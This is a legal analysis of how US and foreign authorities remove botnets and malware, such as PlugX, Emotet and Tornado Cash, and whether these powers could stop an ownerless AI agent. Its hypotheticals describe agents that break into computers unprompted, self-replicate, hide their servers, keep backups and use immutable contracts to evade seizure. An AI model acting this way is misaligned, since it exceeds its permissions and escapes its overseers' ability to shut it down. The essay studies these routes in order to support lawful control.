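Edgar, who teaches cybersecurity and used to be a White House privacy official, accepts in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* (2024) that these operations have been useful and have apparently done no harm, but objects to the legal method. The government is using warrants, which were designed for criminal investigations, to clean up computers, even though the hackers will almost certainly never appear in an American courtroom. The magistrate judge only has to decide whether there is probable cause, not whether the plan will work or what happens if it goes wrong.

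Edgar also objects to the reach of the warrants. Prosecutors obtained four nearly identical warrants against the KV botnet. The warrants covered any infected router in the country, and prosecutors could wait up to 60 days before telling the owners. He worries that officials could use the same reasoning to delete any software that a prosecutor considers illegal, including encryption software if Congress ever banned it.

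In 2022, CyberScoop's *DOJ's Sandworm operation raises questions about how far feds can go* reported similar doubts among former prosecutors. One of them, Shoba Pillay, was satisfied that the government's warrant addressed privacy, but asked whether it was "a bridge too far" for officials to go into private computers and delete things.

Shortly before the rule changed, Justice Department officials replied in *Additional Considerations Regarding the Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* that the law already allowed searches of innocent victims' property, and that it would be odd if police could not search the scene of a crime. They conceded that an online operation always carries some risk of unintended harm, but said that they test their tools first. They also said that people could challenge the warrants afterwards, for example if prosecutors used the evidence at trial, but this safeguard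 offers little protection when there is no trial.

At a conference covered in The Record's *FBI, DOJ defend ‘offensive’ actions against Chinese, Russian operations*, Bryan Vorndran of the FBI said that the bureau starts with public warnings and the manufacturer's repair instructions, then contacts victims directly. In the Exchange case and the 2022 operation against Cyclops Blink, about 7% to 9% of the original victims were still infected after these steps, and only then did the FBI seek warrants to remove the malware. Adam Hickey of the Justice Department called such removals "operations of last resort" and said that knocking on every door would give the hackers time to adapt.

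In the KV affidavit, the FBI presented remote deletion as the "less intrusive" alternative to collecting hundreds of routers from their owners. From least to most intrusive, then, the options are public warnings, direct notice, remote removal and physical seizure.

The Exchange operation followed this order closely. With Snake, the FBI had asked several earlier victims for consent to scan or monitor their computers. One refused the monitoring and another refused to cooperate, so the FBI cannot assume that owners will agree. The public version of the Qakbot affidavit does not describe any earlier attempt to warn the owners of the 200,000 American computers. Coreflood's victims could opt out of the stop command, but these warrants gave owners no such choice before the FBI acted.

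The government has a good record of avoiding harm, as even Edgar acknowledges. But his complaint about the procedure is still valid, because a judge who hears only from the FBI has to take its word that the code is safe. He wants Congress to replace these warrants with a specific power to clean up hijacked devices. Under his proposal, courts could take independent technical advice, and the government would have to audit each operation and report any mistakes.

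### Can the FBI use this warrant against an AI agent?

No court has applied Rule 41(b)(6) to an AI agent, so the following example is an analysis of how it might apply. Suppose an agent exploits a software flaw and copies itself onto 300 office computers in eight states. Every state has at least one federal district, so the computers would be in at least eight districts, which meets the five-district condition. They would also count as damaged on the FBI's theory, since the agent is running on them without permission.

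The offence is the hardest part to establish, because every version requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. Even the versions that cover unintended damage require someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation.

If a criminal built the agent to spread, the agent is a tool and the warrant raises no new difficulty. But if a company gave the agent a legitimate task and it broke into computers without anyone telling it to, the company may have been careless but did not intend to enter or damage anybody's computer, and the agent can't supply the missing intention because it is not a legal person.

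To get a warrant, though, officers need only probable cause, not proof of the offence, and they don't have to name a culprit. In the public version of the Qakbot affidavit, the FBI attributed the botnet to a criminal organisation without naming any of its members. In the first hours, an AI agent's break-in would probably look like any other, and a judge could reasonably conclude that a person was behind it.

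The warrant is therefore easiest to get early, before investigators know whether a human intended the break-ins. If they later find good evidence that no human did, they can't swear otherwise when the first 14 days run out and they need a new warrant. The government might reply that the rule only requires an "investigation" of a violation, and that investigators can look into whether one occurred. That may be enough to bring the application before the right judge, but the government must still show probable cause to connect the property with a crime.

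A statute like the one Edgar proposes could solve this problem for hijacked computers. His outline requires that someone has hijacked the device from an innocent owner, but it does not require a criminal investigation. Congress would still have to make clear that the hijacker need not be human.

An agent that pays for a cloud server and runs there as the contract allows is not damaging it. Paying with a stolen credit card would make the rental fraudulent, but it would not obviously make the server "damaged", because the machine and its data might be unaltered. The server might count as damaged if the agent tampered with the cloud company's systems or other customers' data.

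Some people might also choose to run copies of an agent on their own computers. *Proposed change to U.S. federal criminal procedure Rule 41*, in which the digital rights group Access Now opposed the rule change, made the related point that networks built much like botnets also have lawful uses. A computer is not damaged merely because it runs software that its owner agreed to run. So if an agent ran on 300 hijacked computers, 20 rented servers and 50 volunteers' computers, a warrant under paragraph (B) might reach only the hijacked computers, and the agent could keep running on the others.

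The FBI could assure judges that its commands would affect only infected computers because it was using channels built into the malware, such as Snake's authentication codes and the web shells' passwords. Without such a channel into an agent, the FBI might have to break into each computer another way, and it would have trouble promising that nothing else on the machine would be affected.

It would also have to describe what it was looking for. A distinctive program file would be easy to specify, but a small script that sends requests to a commercial AI model would be harder to distinguish from the software of thousands of legitimate customers.

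### When the location is hidden

Paragraph (A) of the same rule applies when the district where a computer or its information is located "has been concealed through technological means". It covers any crime, not only violations of section 1030(a)(5), and the computers need not be damaged or located in five districts. Caldwell, in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants*, gave the example of finding people who use anonymising software to upload videos of child abuse.

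An agent that hid its server behind similar software could fall under this paragraph. The rule doesn't specify who must have done the concealing, so it might not matter that the agent did it without being told to. But the location must actually have been concealed. It is probably not enough that investigators haven't worked out which of several data centres an agent is using.

Paragraph (A) covers a wider range of crimes but still requires one. If the agent has been cheating people online, the obvious offence is wire fraud, which raises the same problem of intent. Investigators might still get a warrant by showing that a human fraudster was probably responsible.

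Using paragraph (A) to delete an agent would also go beyond the paragraph's original purpose, which was to allow searches of computers that investigators couldn't locate. Once a search has revealed where the agent is, officers can go to a judge in that district and largely no longer need paragraph (A).

### When the data centre is known

For a traditional search, the Justice Department's advice is to find out where the property is and "apply for your warrant there", according to training slides it released during a lawsuit by the campaign group Privacy International (Justice Department, 2020). If an agent is running on a server in a known data centre in Virginia, prosecutors can apply in Virginia, without having to show that the server's location is hidden or that there are damaged computers in five districts.

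An ordinary warrant fits a rented server much better than paragraph (B) does. Rule 41 expressly allows officers to seize electronic storage media, and the Congressional Research Service lists property "used in committing a crime" among the things they can take. They could copy the agent's files and remove the drives it runs on without having to break into the agent or get it to accept a command.

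The warrant still requires a crime. If an agent has broken into other people's systems, investigators could argue that the rented server probably contains evidence of a human hacker's offence. As with the other warrants, that argument weakens if the investigation rules out a human culprit.

Another limit is that cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one physical machine, so seizing it could disconnect businesses that have nothing to do with the agent. A judge could confine the warrant to the agent's account and files, but officers would then probably need the cloud company's help to find them and shut down the right virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others.

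The notice rules would also work differently. Officers who take physical property must give a receipt to the person they took it from or leave one on the premises, which here would mean the data centre. In the Snake investigation, the FBI contacted two cloud customers directly because hackers had broken into their rented servers. With an ownerless agent, the customer's contact address might belong to the agent, so a notice sent there could warn it. Delaying notice is harder when officers want to take hardware, because the statute that permits delay generally requires the warrant to forbid seizing physical property unless the court finds the seizure reasonably necessary.

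Seizing that server would stop only the copy on it. An agent with a backup elsewhere and money in another account could rent a new machine the same day. Officers would need another warrant if the new machine was outside the place described in the first one.

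## A program its controllers had lost: the PlugX removal of 2024 and 2025

Between July 2024 and January 2025, police in France, the United States and several other countries deleted a program called PlugX from thousands of computers. One version had been copying itself from machine to machine for months, apparently without anyone sending it commands. Of all botnet operations, this one is the closest to the case of an AI agent that nobody controls.

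### How Sekoia came to hold the control server

PlugX is a remote access trojan, malware that lets someone remotely run commands on an infected computer and copy files from it. It dates from about 2008, and several Chinese espionage groups have used it. In 2020 a group that security companies call Mustang Panda released a version that spreads through USB drives, probably to collect files from computers kept offline for security.

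The worm moves the contents of a drive into a hidden folder and leaves a shortcut with the drive's name. When somebody plugs the drive into another computer and clicks the shortcut, a window opens with the files they expected, and the worm copies itself onto the computer. It then checks every 30 seconds for new drives to infect, according to SecurityWeek. It also contacts a control server for instructions.

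*A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* (Szappanos, 2023) reported outbreaks in places as far apart as Papua New Guinea and Ghana. The copies all contacted one internet address written into the program. Aimé and Meslay checked that address for the French security company Sekoia and got no response (*Unplugging PlugX*, 2024). On 21 September 2023 they took over the address for $7 and put a simple web server behind it, which was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second.

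Over the next six months, more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries contacted the server, 90,000 to 100,000 of them on a typical day. About 15 countries, led by Nigeria, India and Iran, accounted for over 80% of one day's infections, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*.

These figures count IP addresses rather than computers, because the worm doesn't give each victim an identifier. An office with fifty infected machines may appear as one address, while a home computer may appear as dozens if its internet provider keeps changing its address. The daily figure is the better guide to the botnet's size, and on that basis Aimé and Meslay called it "essentially a small botnet".

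### Had the operators given up control?

Sekoia thought the operators had probably abandoned the server because the worm had spread too widely for them to manage. Whatever the reason, once Sekoia held the address, Mustang Panda could no longer use it to send commands to the infected computers.

Sekoia could have sent commands of its own, because the program could not reliably verify who ran the server it connected to. It would accept commands from anyone who held the server's address or could intercept traffic to it. Aimé and Meslay therefore put "dead" in quotation marks when they described the botnet. They also knew of three other control servers for the worm's variants, and had not established whether anyone was still using them.

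In the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* warrant, from December 2024, an FBI agent swore that there was probable cause to believe Mustang Panda was still deploying this version against American computers. The agent asked the court to delay notice to the computers' owners because publicity might let the hackers change the malware. But the agent also acknowledged that the program contacted a single built-in address and that a French police agency had access to the server there.

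The two accounts are compatible. Mustang Panda was still active, and the FBI listed European shipping companies among its targets in 2024. The group could have released a new version of the worm or looked for another way to control the old one, but it had lost its usual means of directing the copies already in circulation. The FBI also had a legal reason to stress what the hackers might still do, because a court can delay notice only if immediate notice might cause harm, such as the destruction of evidence.

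Takedowns often aim only to cut infected computers off from their operator. *Sality Botnet Linked to 11 Million IPs Disrupted After 23 Years* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that US and European authorities did this to another long-running botnet in 2026. Losing that connection was not enough to stop PlugX from spreading. Months after its operators had lost the server, Sekoia was still seeing about 20,000 new infections a day, according to SecurityWeek, although some of these were probably old victims with new addresses.

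### Two ways to remove it

PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia's server could send it in a single reply, and the same reply worked on every infected computer. PlugX would then delete its files and the settings that made it start with Windows, and stop running. A temporary script would remove what was left and then delete itself. But an infected USB drive would stay infected, so the owner could bring the worm back by clicking the shortcut again.

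The other option was a cleaning program that Sekoia wrote, reusing some of PlugX's code. The server needed six replies to place it on a computer and run it. The program removed the worm from the computer and any infected drive plugged into it, then put the owner's files back in their original locations. It could not clean drives that were unplugged at the time.

Aimé and Meslay considered this second option "very intrusive" because it rearranged the folders on people's drives and deleted the copies of files that the worm had collected there. If the delete command failed, some malware would most likely remain, but a mistake in the cleaning program could cause someone to lose documents.

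The cleaning program would also have been harder to justify legally, because it would have put new code on a private computer and changed the owner's files. The delete command used a function already in the malware and removed nothing else. The drive might also have belonged to somebody other than the computer's owner, such as a colleague or a client, and the collected files might have been evidence of what the spies were after.

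The American warrant would not have covered the cleaning program. It identified infected computers as the property to be searched and allowed the FBI to delete PlugX from them, but did not mention drives or the files on them. The FBI would have had to request broader authority, which a court might have granted, since the FBI had already obtained permission to install an uninstaller in the Qakbot case.

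The authorities mostly chose the delete command, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. They accepted that some of the computers they cleaned would become infected again.

### Asking each state for permission

Sekoia could technically have sent the delete command to every infected computer that contacted its server, wherever in the world it was. It decided not to because of the legal problems of altering strangers' computers, and left the choice to each country's police and cybersecurity authorities. Sekoia called this "sovereign disinfection". As The Record describes it, the process worked as follows:

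1. A country's authorities sent Sekoia a list of the networks they were willing to have cleaned. A list of networks was more reliable than a country's name because a computer in one country may reach the internet through another, for example over a satellite link.
2. Sekoia gave the authorities access to the removal system for three months.
3. Whenever an infected computer on a listed network contacted the server during that time, the server replied with a removal command or the cleaning program.

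Sekoia later built a web portal where officials could see the infections in their country and select networks or ranges of addresses to clean.

This arrangement dealt with the objection that a foreign company or police force was altering computers on a state's territory without permission, but it gave the computers' owners no say. A state's permission also can't give its own officials powers they lack under national law.

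The Paris prosecutor's office launched the removal on 18 July 2024 with French police and the national cybersecurity agency. Europol, the EU's police agency, helped offer Sekoia's method to other countries. The Hacker News (2024) reported that about a hundred victims in France, Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria benefited from the removal early on.

Even in France, the legal basis for this kind of operation was uncertain. At a June 2025 hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 11* (2025), the lawmaker Éric Bothorel said French criminal procedure needed several changes, including a legal framework for remotely cleaning computers that criminals were using without the owners' knowledge. Johanna Brousse, who headed the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, replied more generally that her section relied on a generic provision about searches and data capture for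 some special techniques, and that she was not certain the techniques fitted it. Neither mentioned PlugX, but Brousse's section had taken part in the PlugX operation.

Of the 34 countries that asked Sekoia for records of infections, 22 were interested in removing the worm and only ten went ahead. The server sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, far fewer than the at least 90,000 that had been contacting it every day. In a report updated in December 2024, which The Hacker News quoted, Sekoia wrote that the low number was not surprising because the countries that requested removal were not the most infected and some had listed only particular networks or addresses.

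### Nine warrants in the United States

The FBI had counted at least 45,000 IP addresses in the United States contacting the server since September 2023. It obtained its first warrant from a federal court in Philadelphia on 28 August 2024, under the rule that covers damaged computers located in five or more districts. Each warrant lasted 14 days. An infected computer could receive the delete command only when it was switched on and contacted the server, so the FBI kept applying for new warrants. The ninth expired on 3 January 2025.

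When an infected computer made contact, the server first requested its internet address. If the address was American, the server sent the delete command. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or send back any of their contents.

The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. It is unclear whether Sekoia's total of 5,539 addresses includes these. One computer can use many addresses over 15 months, so the gap between 45,000 addresses and 4,258 computers and networks does not mean that the FBI missed nine computers in ten.

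As in earlier operations, the FBI relied on public notices and internet providers to notify owners. The providers would receive a copy of the warrant and a receipt to pass on to each affected customer. The FBI asked the court to let it delay notice until 11 January 2025, more than four months after it had deleted PlugX from some of the computers.

### Without a controller, but not without an author

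The PlugX removal shows that police can get a court's permission to delete a program its operators can no longer direct. But the court did not have to decide whether the loss of control mattered, because the FBI had sworn that the hackers were still active.

Losing control of the worm probably would not have made a difference. The offence in the warrant was knowingly transmitting a program and thereby intentionally damaging a computer. Mustang Panda committed the act when it released the worm, and losing control later did not undo the crime, just as an arsonist is still guilty after the fire gets out of hand. Mustang Panda designed the worm to spread, which is the obvious reply if a defence lawyer objects that nobody intended a particular infection years later, when a traveller carried a USB drive to a country of no interest to the hackers.

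The same reasoning would cover some ownerless AI agents. Suppose a criminal builds an agent to break into computers, then dies or loses the password to the account that controls it. The agent keeps running with no one in charge, but the break-ins still result from a person's crime, so a warrant like the PlugX ones should be available.

The situation would be different if a business launched an agent to do honest bookkeeping and the agent started breaking into computers on its own. Payment records might quickly identify the business, but the human intent that the warrant depends on could still be missing. The FBI was able to renew its PlugX warrant eight times partly because nothing it learned in those four months cast doubt on Mustang Panda's responsibility. Investigators of a bookkeeping agent could not count on that.

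PlugX was also unusually easy to delete. It accepted commands from whoever held one address, and every copy responded the same way, so a test on a few machines was good evidence of what would happen on thousands. An AI agent might not accept commands this way, and its copies might have picked up different tools and files, so a test on a few would be much weaker evidence. If the agent depends on a commercial AI model, it may be simpler to ask the model's provider to cut off the agent's account.

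Sovereign disinfection could work for an agent running in many countries if somebody has the technical means to stop it. But low participation would matter more than it did with PlugX, whose leftover copies mostly just waited for instructions and infected more USB drives. A leftover copy of an agent could carry on with its task from any country that had not agreed to the removal, and might be able to rent new servers in the countries that had.

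## Software that nobody owns: the Tornado Cash ruling and seizure without an owner

PlugX had lost its operators, but every copy sat on a computer that somebody owned. The closest an American court has come to ruling on an ownerless agent is a 2024 federal appeals decision about Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its developers had deliberately given up control of part of the software, and the court decided that this part was not property.

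### How Tornado Cash worked

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a public record of transactions that a network of independent computers maintains, so anyone can see which account paid which. Ethereum also stores smart contracts, programs that carry out transactions automatically when somebody sends them money or instructions. Judge Willett explains in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) that some smart contracts have a manager who can change them. Others are immutable, so nobody can alter or remove them, and a developer who makes a contract immutable can't take back control.

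The developers uploaded the first Tornado Cash contracts in 2019. A user who wanted privacy could send 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, to a pool that took deposits of that size, and receive a secret key. The key let the user withdraw 100 ether to a different account, and no human handled either transaction. An observer could easily match the withdrawal to the deposit if the pool had only one user, but this became very hard with thousands of users.

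In 2020 the developers held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, which made at least 20 contracts immutable, including the pools. They then created an organisation whose token holders could vote on new projects and some optional features but had no power over the pools.

Some people used Tornado Cash for ordinary reasons. One had donated to Ukraine's war effort and worried that Russian hackers would trace the gift. But North Korea's Lazarus Group also used it to launder stolen money. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) put the total laundered since 2019 at more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by Lazarus.

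On 8 August 2022 the department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added Tornado Cash's website and 37 of its smart contracts to the sanctions list. Three months later it replaced this with a broader listing of 53 Ethereum addresses. Americans could no longer legally use the pools, but sanctions don't shut software down, so the pools kept running and the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

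### What the Fifth Circuit decided

OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash mainly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Six users sued, and a trial judge in Texas ruled for the government. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed that ruling on 26 November 2024.

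The Act does not define "property", so Willett turned to dictionaries and older cases and concluded that property is something a person can own. Owning something requires some control over it, and one of the most important elements of ownership is the right to keep other people out. Nobody could keep others out of the pools, so the pools were not property.

OFAC pointed to its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". The court replied that everything on OFAC's list was still something a person could own. It also held that a smart contract of this kind is not a contract, because a contract needs two parties and there was nobody on the other side. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, but Tornado Cash's developers couldn't shut them down the way an owner can unplug a vending machine. The pools were not a service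 either, because they were tools that people used and involved no human effort.

The government also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools, much as an inventor profits from a patent. The court found that the fees came from a separate, mutable contract that users could avoid. It saw no evidence that any foreign national had collected the fees.

The pools differed from lost property because nobody could take control of them. A wallet lying in the street has no known owner, but somebody could own it, and the court did not say that a thing stops being property when its owner disappears. The court also did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that OFAC could sanction, or whether it had an "interest" in the pools.

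The government did not appeal, according to *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) by the law firm Venable. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025 and described this as a matter of discretion. The same day, government lawyers told the trial court that the case was now moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide (U.S. Department of Justice, *Notice*, 2025). The judge disagreed. In an order quoted in Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory*, he pointed out that officials had not ruled out sanctioning Tornado Cash again. In April he permanently barred the Treasury Department from enforcing the sanctions (Keely, *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*, 2025).

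A trial judge in Florida upheld the sanctions in 2023, but another appeals court vacated that ruling in July 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*. That leaves *Van Loon* as the only appeals court decision on the point, and courts outside the Fifth Circuit don't have to follow it.

The decision did not protect the software's founders. When OFAC (2025) delisted Tornado Cash, it kept one of them, Roman Semenov, on the list under its North Korea sanctions. The criminal cases against him and another founder, Roman Storm, also continued.

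Lawyers have read the ruling narrowly. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that many organisations of this type keep some control over their software, so the court's reasoning would not seem to apply to them. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* adds that developers who build in a way to upgrade their contracts may bring them back within OFAC's reach. This gives developers an awkward incentive to discard any off switch, since keeping one makes them easier to sanction. Willett acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of uncontrollable technology escaping sanctions, but said it was up to Congress to fix the statute.

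### Bringing a case against the property

Courts have long used in rem actions, brought against the property itself, when an owner is missing. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, give the example of the 1828 case *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*. Naming the property as defendant lets a court decide who gets it when the owner is unknown or out of reach, and doesn't imply that the property did anything wrong. The result binds everyone with an interest in the property, including people who never came to court.

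Trademark owners can bring this kind of case against a domain name under the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act of 1999. They must show that the name violates their trademark rights and that they either can't find the person responsible or can't bring that person before an American court. If they can't find the person, they must write to the postal and email addresses in the registration record and publish whatever notice the court orders. The court can then cancel the name or transfer it, but can't award damages. A bank could use this law against an agent running a fake version of the bank's website, but not if the agent's web address was a meaningless string of letters.

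Civil forfeiture is the government's version, and it covers far more kinds of property. A typical case goes like this:

1. Officers obtain a seizure warrant by showing a judge probable cause. The owner doesn't have to know about it in advance.
2. The government files a complaint against the property. It must send notice to anyone who reasonably appears to have a claim, and it usually also posts a notice on an official website for at least 30 days.
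3. Anyone who wants the property back must file a claim under penalty of perjury, saying who they are and what their interest is. People who receive direct notice get at least 35 days. Others generally have 60 days from the first day of the online notice.
4. If somebody files a valid claim, the government must prove that the property is more likely than not subject to forfeiture. A claimant can still win as an "innocent owner", for example by proving that they didn't know about the crime.
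5. If nobody files a claim, the government can ask for a default judgment and keep the property.

For most property worth $500,000 or less, an agency can complete the forfeiture without going to court, unless somebody files a claim.

An AI agent could not file a claim to seized property. Alexander and colleagues found that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter treats AI systems as objects, and an object can't own property or swear to a claim. The agent's developer, last known operator or host could file if they had an interest in the property. Direct notice might reach only the agent's own account, but by then officers would already have seized the property.

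Civil forfeiture therefore works without an owner or a conviction, but it requires a crime. The property usually has to be the proceeds of an offence such as computer hacking or wire fraud, or to have been involved in money laundering. Tools can be harder to forfeit than proceeds, because the CFAA's provision on tools used for hacking is written for sentencing a convicted person. If an agent broke into computers without any human intending it, the government would face the same gap as when it applies for a botnet warrant.

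Congress could close that gap. Federal food and drug law already lets the government seize a mislabelled product without proving that anyone meant to deceive. In 1941, for example, a court heard a case under that law against packages of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness. No similar law exists for dangerous AI agents.

### Which parts of an agent could the government take?

An agent is spread over several things with different owners, and the law would treat each one separately. No court has heard such a case, so the following is analysis.

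**The cryptocurrency wallet** is a good target if the agent got its money through crime. In 2020 the Justice Department brought a forfeiture case against about 69,370 bitcoin linked to the Silk Road drug market, identifying the hacker who had taken them only as "Individual X". But that hacker had agreed to hand over the coins. Whoever has a wallet's private key controls the money, and winning in court does not give the government the key. Officers might find it among the agent's files on a seized server. With some currencies, they could instead ask the company that issued the coins to freeze them. Taking the money would not stop the agent immediately, but could leave it unable to pay for its next server.

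If the agent earned the money legally, the government cannot take it through forfeiture. States can take custody of bank accounts whose owners have vanished, but usually only after years of inactivity, and the agent's use would keep the account active.

**The domain name** is easy to take if an American company runs the registry and the government can connect the name to a crime. Seizing it would cut off customers or victims who reach the agent through that address, but would not stop the agent.

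The cloud company owns the rented server. It could contest a permanent forfeiture as an innocent owner and would probably win. The government has little reason to seek forfeiture, because an ordinary search warrant already covers the drives.

**A running copy** of an agent exists only while a machine is running it, so only the machine can be physically seized. *Van Loon* would be a weak argument for leaving the copy alone, because the host can end the program and keep everyone else from using it, and nobody had that control over the Tornado Cash pools.

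**The weights** are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. If the agent uses a commercial model over the internet, the weights are on the developer's computers and have a known owner. If the agent runs its own copy of a freely published model, officers can seize the drive that holds the copy, but thousands of other people may lawfully have the same file. If someone stole the weights, the developer could reclaim them.

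So the wallet, the domain name and the drives could all be seized even if the agent has no owner, provided they can be connected to a crime. *Van Loon* would become a serious obstacle if the agent kept its money in an immutable smart contract. The contract could hold the agent's savings and pay anyone who agreed to host a copy of the agent, though running a large AI model on Ethereum would be impractical because so many computers would have to repeat every step. On the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, OFAC couldn't block that contract. The court did not decide who owns the coins held in such a contract, so prosecutors could perhaps win them by default and still have no way to withdraw them. They would do better to go after the hosts who accepted the payments.

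### Giving the agent an owner

Fagan would avoid much of this by giving every agent an owner. When an agent can be traced to the company that made it, he would apply accession, the rule that gives the owner of a cow its calf. He imagines a company that builds an agent to search patent records and tells it to make a profit. The agent then sets up its own business, based on discoveries it never reported to the company. Fagan argues that the company should own that business, since nothing the agent produced would exist without the company's original work. The company could also be liable for the harm the agent does, even if the company had been careful.

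The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested instead that nobody owns an agent that another agent created without being told to. Both men see a danger in leaving such agents without an owner, because people could disown their AI systems, keep enjoying the benefits and pay no tax.

Under accession, the business that launched the runaway bookkeeping agent would still own it, so a court could order the business to shut it down. But accession would not make a botnet warrant any easier to get.

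For agents that can't be traced, Fagan's rule would in some cases reward the first person to take control, which is harder to reconcile with existing law. Someone who breaks into a cloud server to capture an agent may be violating the CFAA, so Congress or the courts would have to decide who is allowed to try. Few people may volunteer if the new owner has to pay for damage the agent has already done. Fagan suggests that governments or charities could offer bounties when an agent costs more to capture than it is worth. But bounties would not help with software like the Tornado Cash pools, which nobody can capture.

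*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes settling ownership before anything goes wrong. It describes a man who lets an AI assistant improve his slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which one made that decision.

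Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that AI agents run but identifiable humans must own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. It would have a secure digital certificate, and no action would legally count as the company's without it. The company would also hold the agents' money and computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect this to give the agents a reason to obey the law, since damages would come out of resources the agents need.

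That last part is a prediction about how agents will behave, and it may be wrong about an agent that only needs to run for an hour. The ownership rule is more immediately useful because a court could freeze an A-corp's assets, including its computing power, without first finding every copy of the agent. Arbel and colleagues accept that companies won't adopt the system widely enough unless the law requires it. Even if it did, an agent running on stolen computers would have no reason to register unless banks and hosts refused to deal with agents that had no certificate.

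### A company with no members

Some legal scholars think an agent could already operate through a company that has no humans in it. Shawn Bayern, whose work Fagan discusses, has described how someone could form a limited liability company (LLC), sign an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides, and then leave the company.

An ordinary corporation wouldn't work because its directors have to be human, but LLC law is more flexible. Under a model statute that many states have used, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Fagan points out that the statute doesn't list this among the rules an operating agreement can't change, so the founder might be able to remove the limit. New York allows 180 days or whatever period the agreement sets. But that period is meant to give the last member's representative time to bring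 in a new member, and a judge might not accept an agreement that sets it at a thousand years. Fagan says that companies with no human managers are probably prohibited and that their status after the 90 days is uncertain.

If it did work, the agent would no longer be ownerless in the sense used here, since the company could own the agent's wallet and rent its servers. The authorities could then sue the company by name and win by default if it didn't respond. OFAC could also block the company's property if the company was foreign and met the other conditions for sanctions.

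But the company could file a claim for seized money, argue that it was an innocent owner and enforce its contract with the host. It would need a human lawyer, because companies can't represent themselves in federal court, and the lawyer would have to decide whether instructions from software count as instructions from a client. Criminal intent would also remain a problem, because prosecutors normally prove a company's intent through the people who work for it, and nobody would work for this one.

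The company's dissolution might be the simplest way to stop the agent. A dissolved company still has to settle its debts and dispose of its property, and a court can sometimes appoint someone to do that. That person would have legal authority to close the accounts and switch off the servers, even if nobody had committed a crime.

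## Powers outside the United States: Emotet, Australia and Japan

The US government's powers to alter private computers depend on a crime, so they may not apply when no human meant to commit one. Other countries face the same problem to different degrees. German police removed the Emotet botnet in 2021 as part of a criminal investigation. Australian police can get a warrant to disrupt an offence without knowing who is behind it. Since October 2026, Japanese police have been able to act against a computer because its traffic is dangerous.

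### A removal date for Emotet

Emotet was malware that opened infected computers to other criminals, including the groups behind Trickbot and the Ryuk ransomware. It depended on several hundred servers around the world, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*. In Germany alone it caused at least €14.5 million of damage, according to a joint announcement by Frankfurt prosecutors and the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), Germany's federal criminal police, reported in BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021).

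On 26 January 2021, police in several countries took over Emotet's servers. They then used the botnet's own update system against it:

1. Police sent infected computers a new configuration, which made them contact servers run by the BKA instead of the criminals' servers. Vumetric's *Emotet malware forcibly removed today by German police update* (2021) describes this step.
2. They also sent a file called EmotetLoader.dll, with an instruction to remove Emotet at 1 p.m. on 25 April by the computer's own clock, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*.
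3. On that date the file was to stop Emotet's running processes, delete its Windows services and remove the setting that started it automatically.

Unlike the Coreflood stop command, the Emotet file needed no further contact with a server. The delay gave investigators almost three months to see which computers were infected. The FBI passed those computers' internet addresses to hosting companies.

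German authorities presented the operation as part of a criminal investigation. Perseus, a German security company, quotes their press release as saying that the malware on "affected German victim systems" had become unusable for the perpetrators. The computers could communicate only with servers that preserved evidence. Preserving evidence is a good reason for redirecting the traffic, which showed who was infected, but a weaker one for the deletion in April, which removed the malware without preserving anything.

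The press release mentioned German victims, but the file also reached computers in other countries. Ikeda (2021), in *Emotet Malware Taken Down By Global Law Enforcement Effort*, put the total at 1.6 million devices and called the method potentially legally problematic. In an affidavit quoted in BornCity's *Details of Emotet uninstallation by law enforcement officials*, the US Justice Department specified that "foreign law enforcement officials, not FBI agents" had replaced the malware on an overseas server with the police file. That may explain why the FBI thought it had not altered American computers itself, but it does not explain what entitled foreign officers to alter them. Sekoia later avoided this problem with PlugX by asking each country first.

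### Australia's data disruption warrant

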